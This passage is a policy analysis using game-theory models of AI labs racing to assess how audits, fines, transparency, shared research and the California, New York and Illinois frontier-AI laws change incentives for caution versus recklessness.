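An audit that everyone has to buy lowers all four payoffs equally, so its price does not affect the choice between caution and recklessness, though a small company may still find it too expensive to stay in the race. Audits affect that choice only if there are consequences when the auditor finds a problem. With a fine of 10 and a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 1. If audits double that chance, the expected penalty rises to 2, and recklessness disappears in the hawk-dove example.

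September's White House accord includes external audits but no penalties. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because a company that arrives first would gain as much as before. If every lab had to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the racing labs in the model would raise their research share from 50% to 75%. The risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

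Audits might also make safety research more productive, but the labs would again use part of the benefit to go faster. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their old research share, the risk would fall to 63%. Because they speed up instead, it falls only to 66%. Gan's model does not cover how well audits detect problems, so audits could still help in ways the model leaves out.

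### Two kinds of transparency

Publishing what a company does for safety changes no payoff directly. It lets rivals respond, and whether that helps depends on the game.

In the coordination game with a tipping point of one third, a company should be cautious if it thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that its rival is reckless. Good information about the rival can give it that confidence, which is why Abraham and colleagues stress verification. In their prisoner's dilemma, recklessness is the better choice for the company even if it is confident that its rival will be cautious.

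In the hawk-dove game, transparency makes clashes between reckless developers rarer but can make it more likely that at least one developer is reckless. Two developers that choose without seeing each other are both reckless 16% of the time and both cautious 36% of the time. If one chooses first and the other can see its choice, exactly one will be reckless. Clashes disappear, but the chance that at least one developer is reckless rises from 64% to 100%. A regulator should therefore welcome this change if it is worried about price wars, but not if it is worried about a catastrophe from a single company.

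Publishing research findings, by contrast, changes the payoffs. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once. No lab can then get ahead, and any lab that speeds up brings the danger closer for all of them. The labs therefore slow to the pace of the unlimited common rule. In RAND's race, such sharing would raise x, the cautious side's chance of finishing first, towards one half, the point at which there is no gain from accelerating.

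Partial sharing is less effective. Raising x from 0.25 to 0.45 reduces g from 20 to 4, which is below the shared harm of 5, so an all-cautious field becomes stable, but an all-reckless field remains stable too. Gan also warns that real companies publish with a delay, keep some work private, and cannot easily share findings at home without helping foreign rivals.

| Measure | Payoffs it changes | Effect on the choice |
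|---|---|---|
| Liability | T and P fall, up to what the company can pay | Raises k |
| Fine for recklessness | T and P fall by the fine times the chance of paying it | Raises k |
| Reward for caution | R and S rise | The same as raising k |
| Audit or registration fees | All four fall equally | None |
| Publishing safety practices | None directly | Lets rivals match or exploit caution |
| Publishing research findings at once | T falls and S rises | Removes the gain from going faster |

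### What the state laws change

Three American states have laws for the largest AI developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in 2027. All three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The Illinois law is the first to require outside audits (KPMG, *State AI Safety Laws*).

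New York's fines are tiny compared with the prize. The state can fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. Suppose the prize V is $4 billion and C is $10 billion. Even if a reckless developer were certain to pay $3 million, the reckless share would fall only from 40% to 39.94%.

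SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed much larger fines, up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. If a model's computing power costs $1 billion, SB 1047's fines could have reached $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for later ones. Fines that large would reduce the reckless share in this example to 38% and 34%, so most of the recklessness would remain.

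The fines also punish only breaches of legal duties, such as failing to report an incident, and a company can be reckless without breaching any. If its framework promises little, it can easily keep to it. In the 2021 pledge model of Han and colleagues, rivals would take a developer's refusal to pledge as a warning. Large developers in these states have to publish a framework, so rivals must read it closely to learn whether it amounts to a pledge.

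A public scandal could cost a company far more than $3 million, but not all of the information will be public. New York requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). Confidentiality may make companies more willing to report honestly, but it also prevents customers from punishing the company and rivals from responding to what happened. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes a secure channel for states to share these reports. That might improve enforcement, but rivals would still not see them.

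The chance of having to pay is hard to estimate. In November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The separate office that will receive the reports had made its first full-time hire only two months earlier (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The federal Department of Justice also has a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws (Wilson Center, *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year*). KPMG thought it was unclear whether the task force would challenge these three.

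According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), state bills had been moving away from liability and towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. That shift makes most sense if AI companies are playing a coordination game, in which seeing that other companies are cautious would matter more to them than the threat of a fine. In a hawk-dove game or a prisoner's dilemma, laws that require a lot of disclosure but impose only small penalties would barely reduce the incentive to be reckless.

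A law's coverage matters most when one reckless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, because the companies left out may then account for most of the remaining risk. When harm instead grows with the average level of recklessness, leaving out a few small or distant companies adds little to it. New York's duty to publish a safety framework applies only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller ones must still report incidents. The law also covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.
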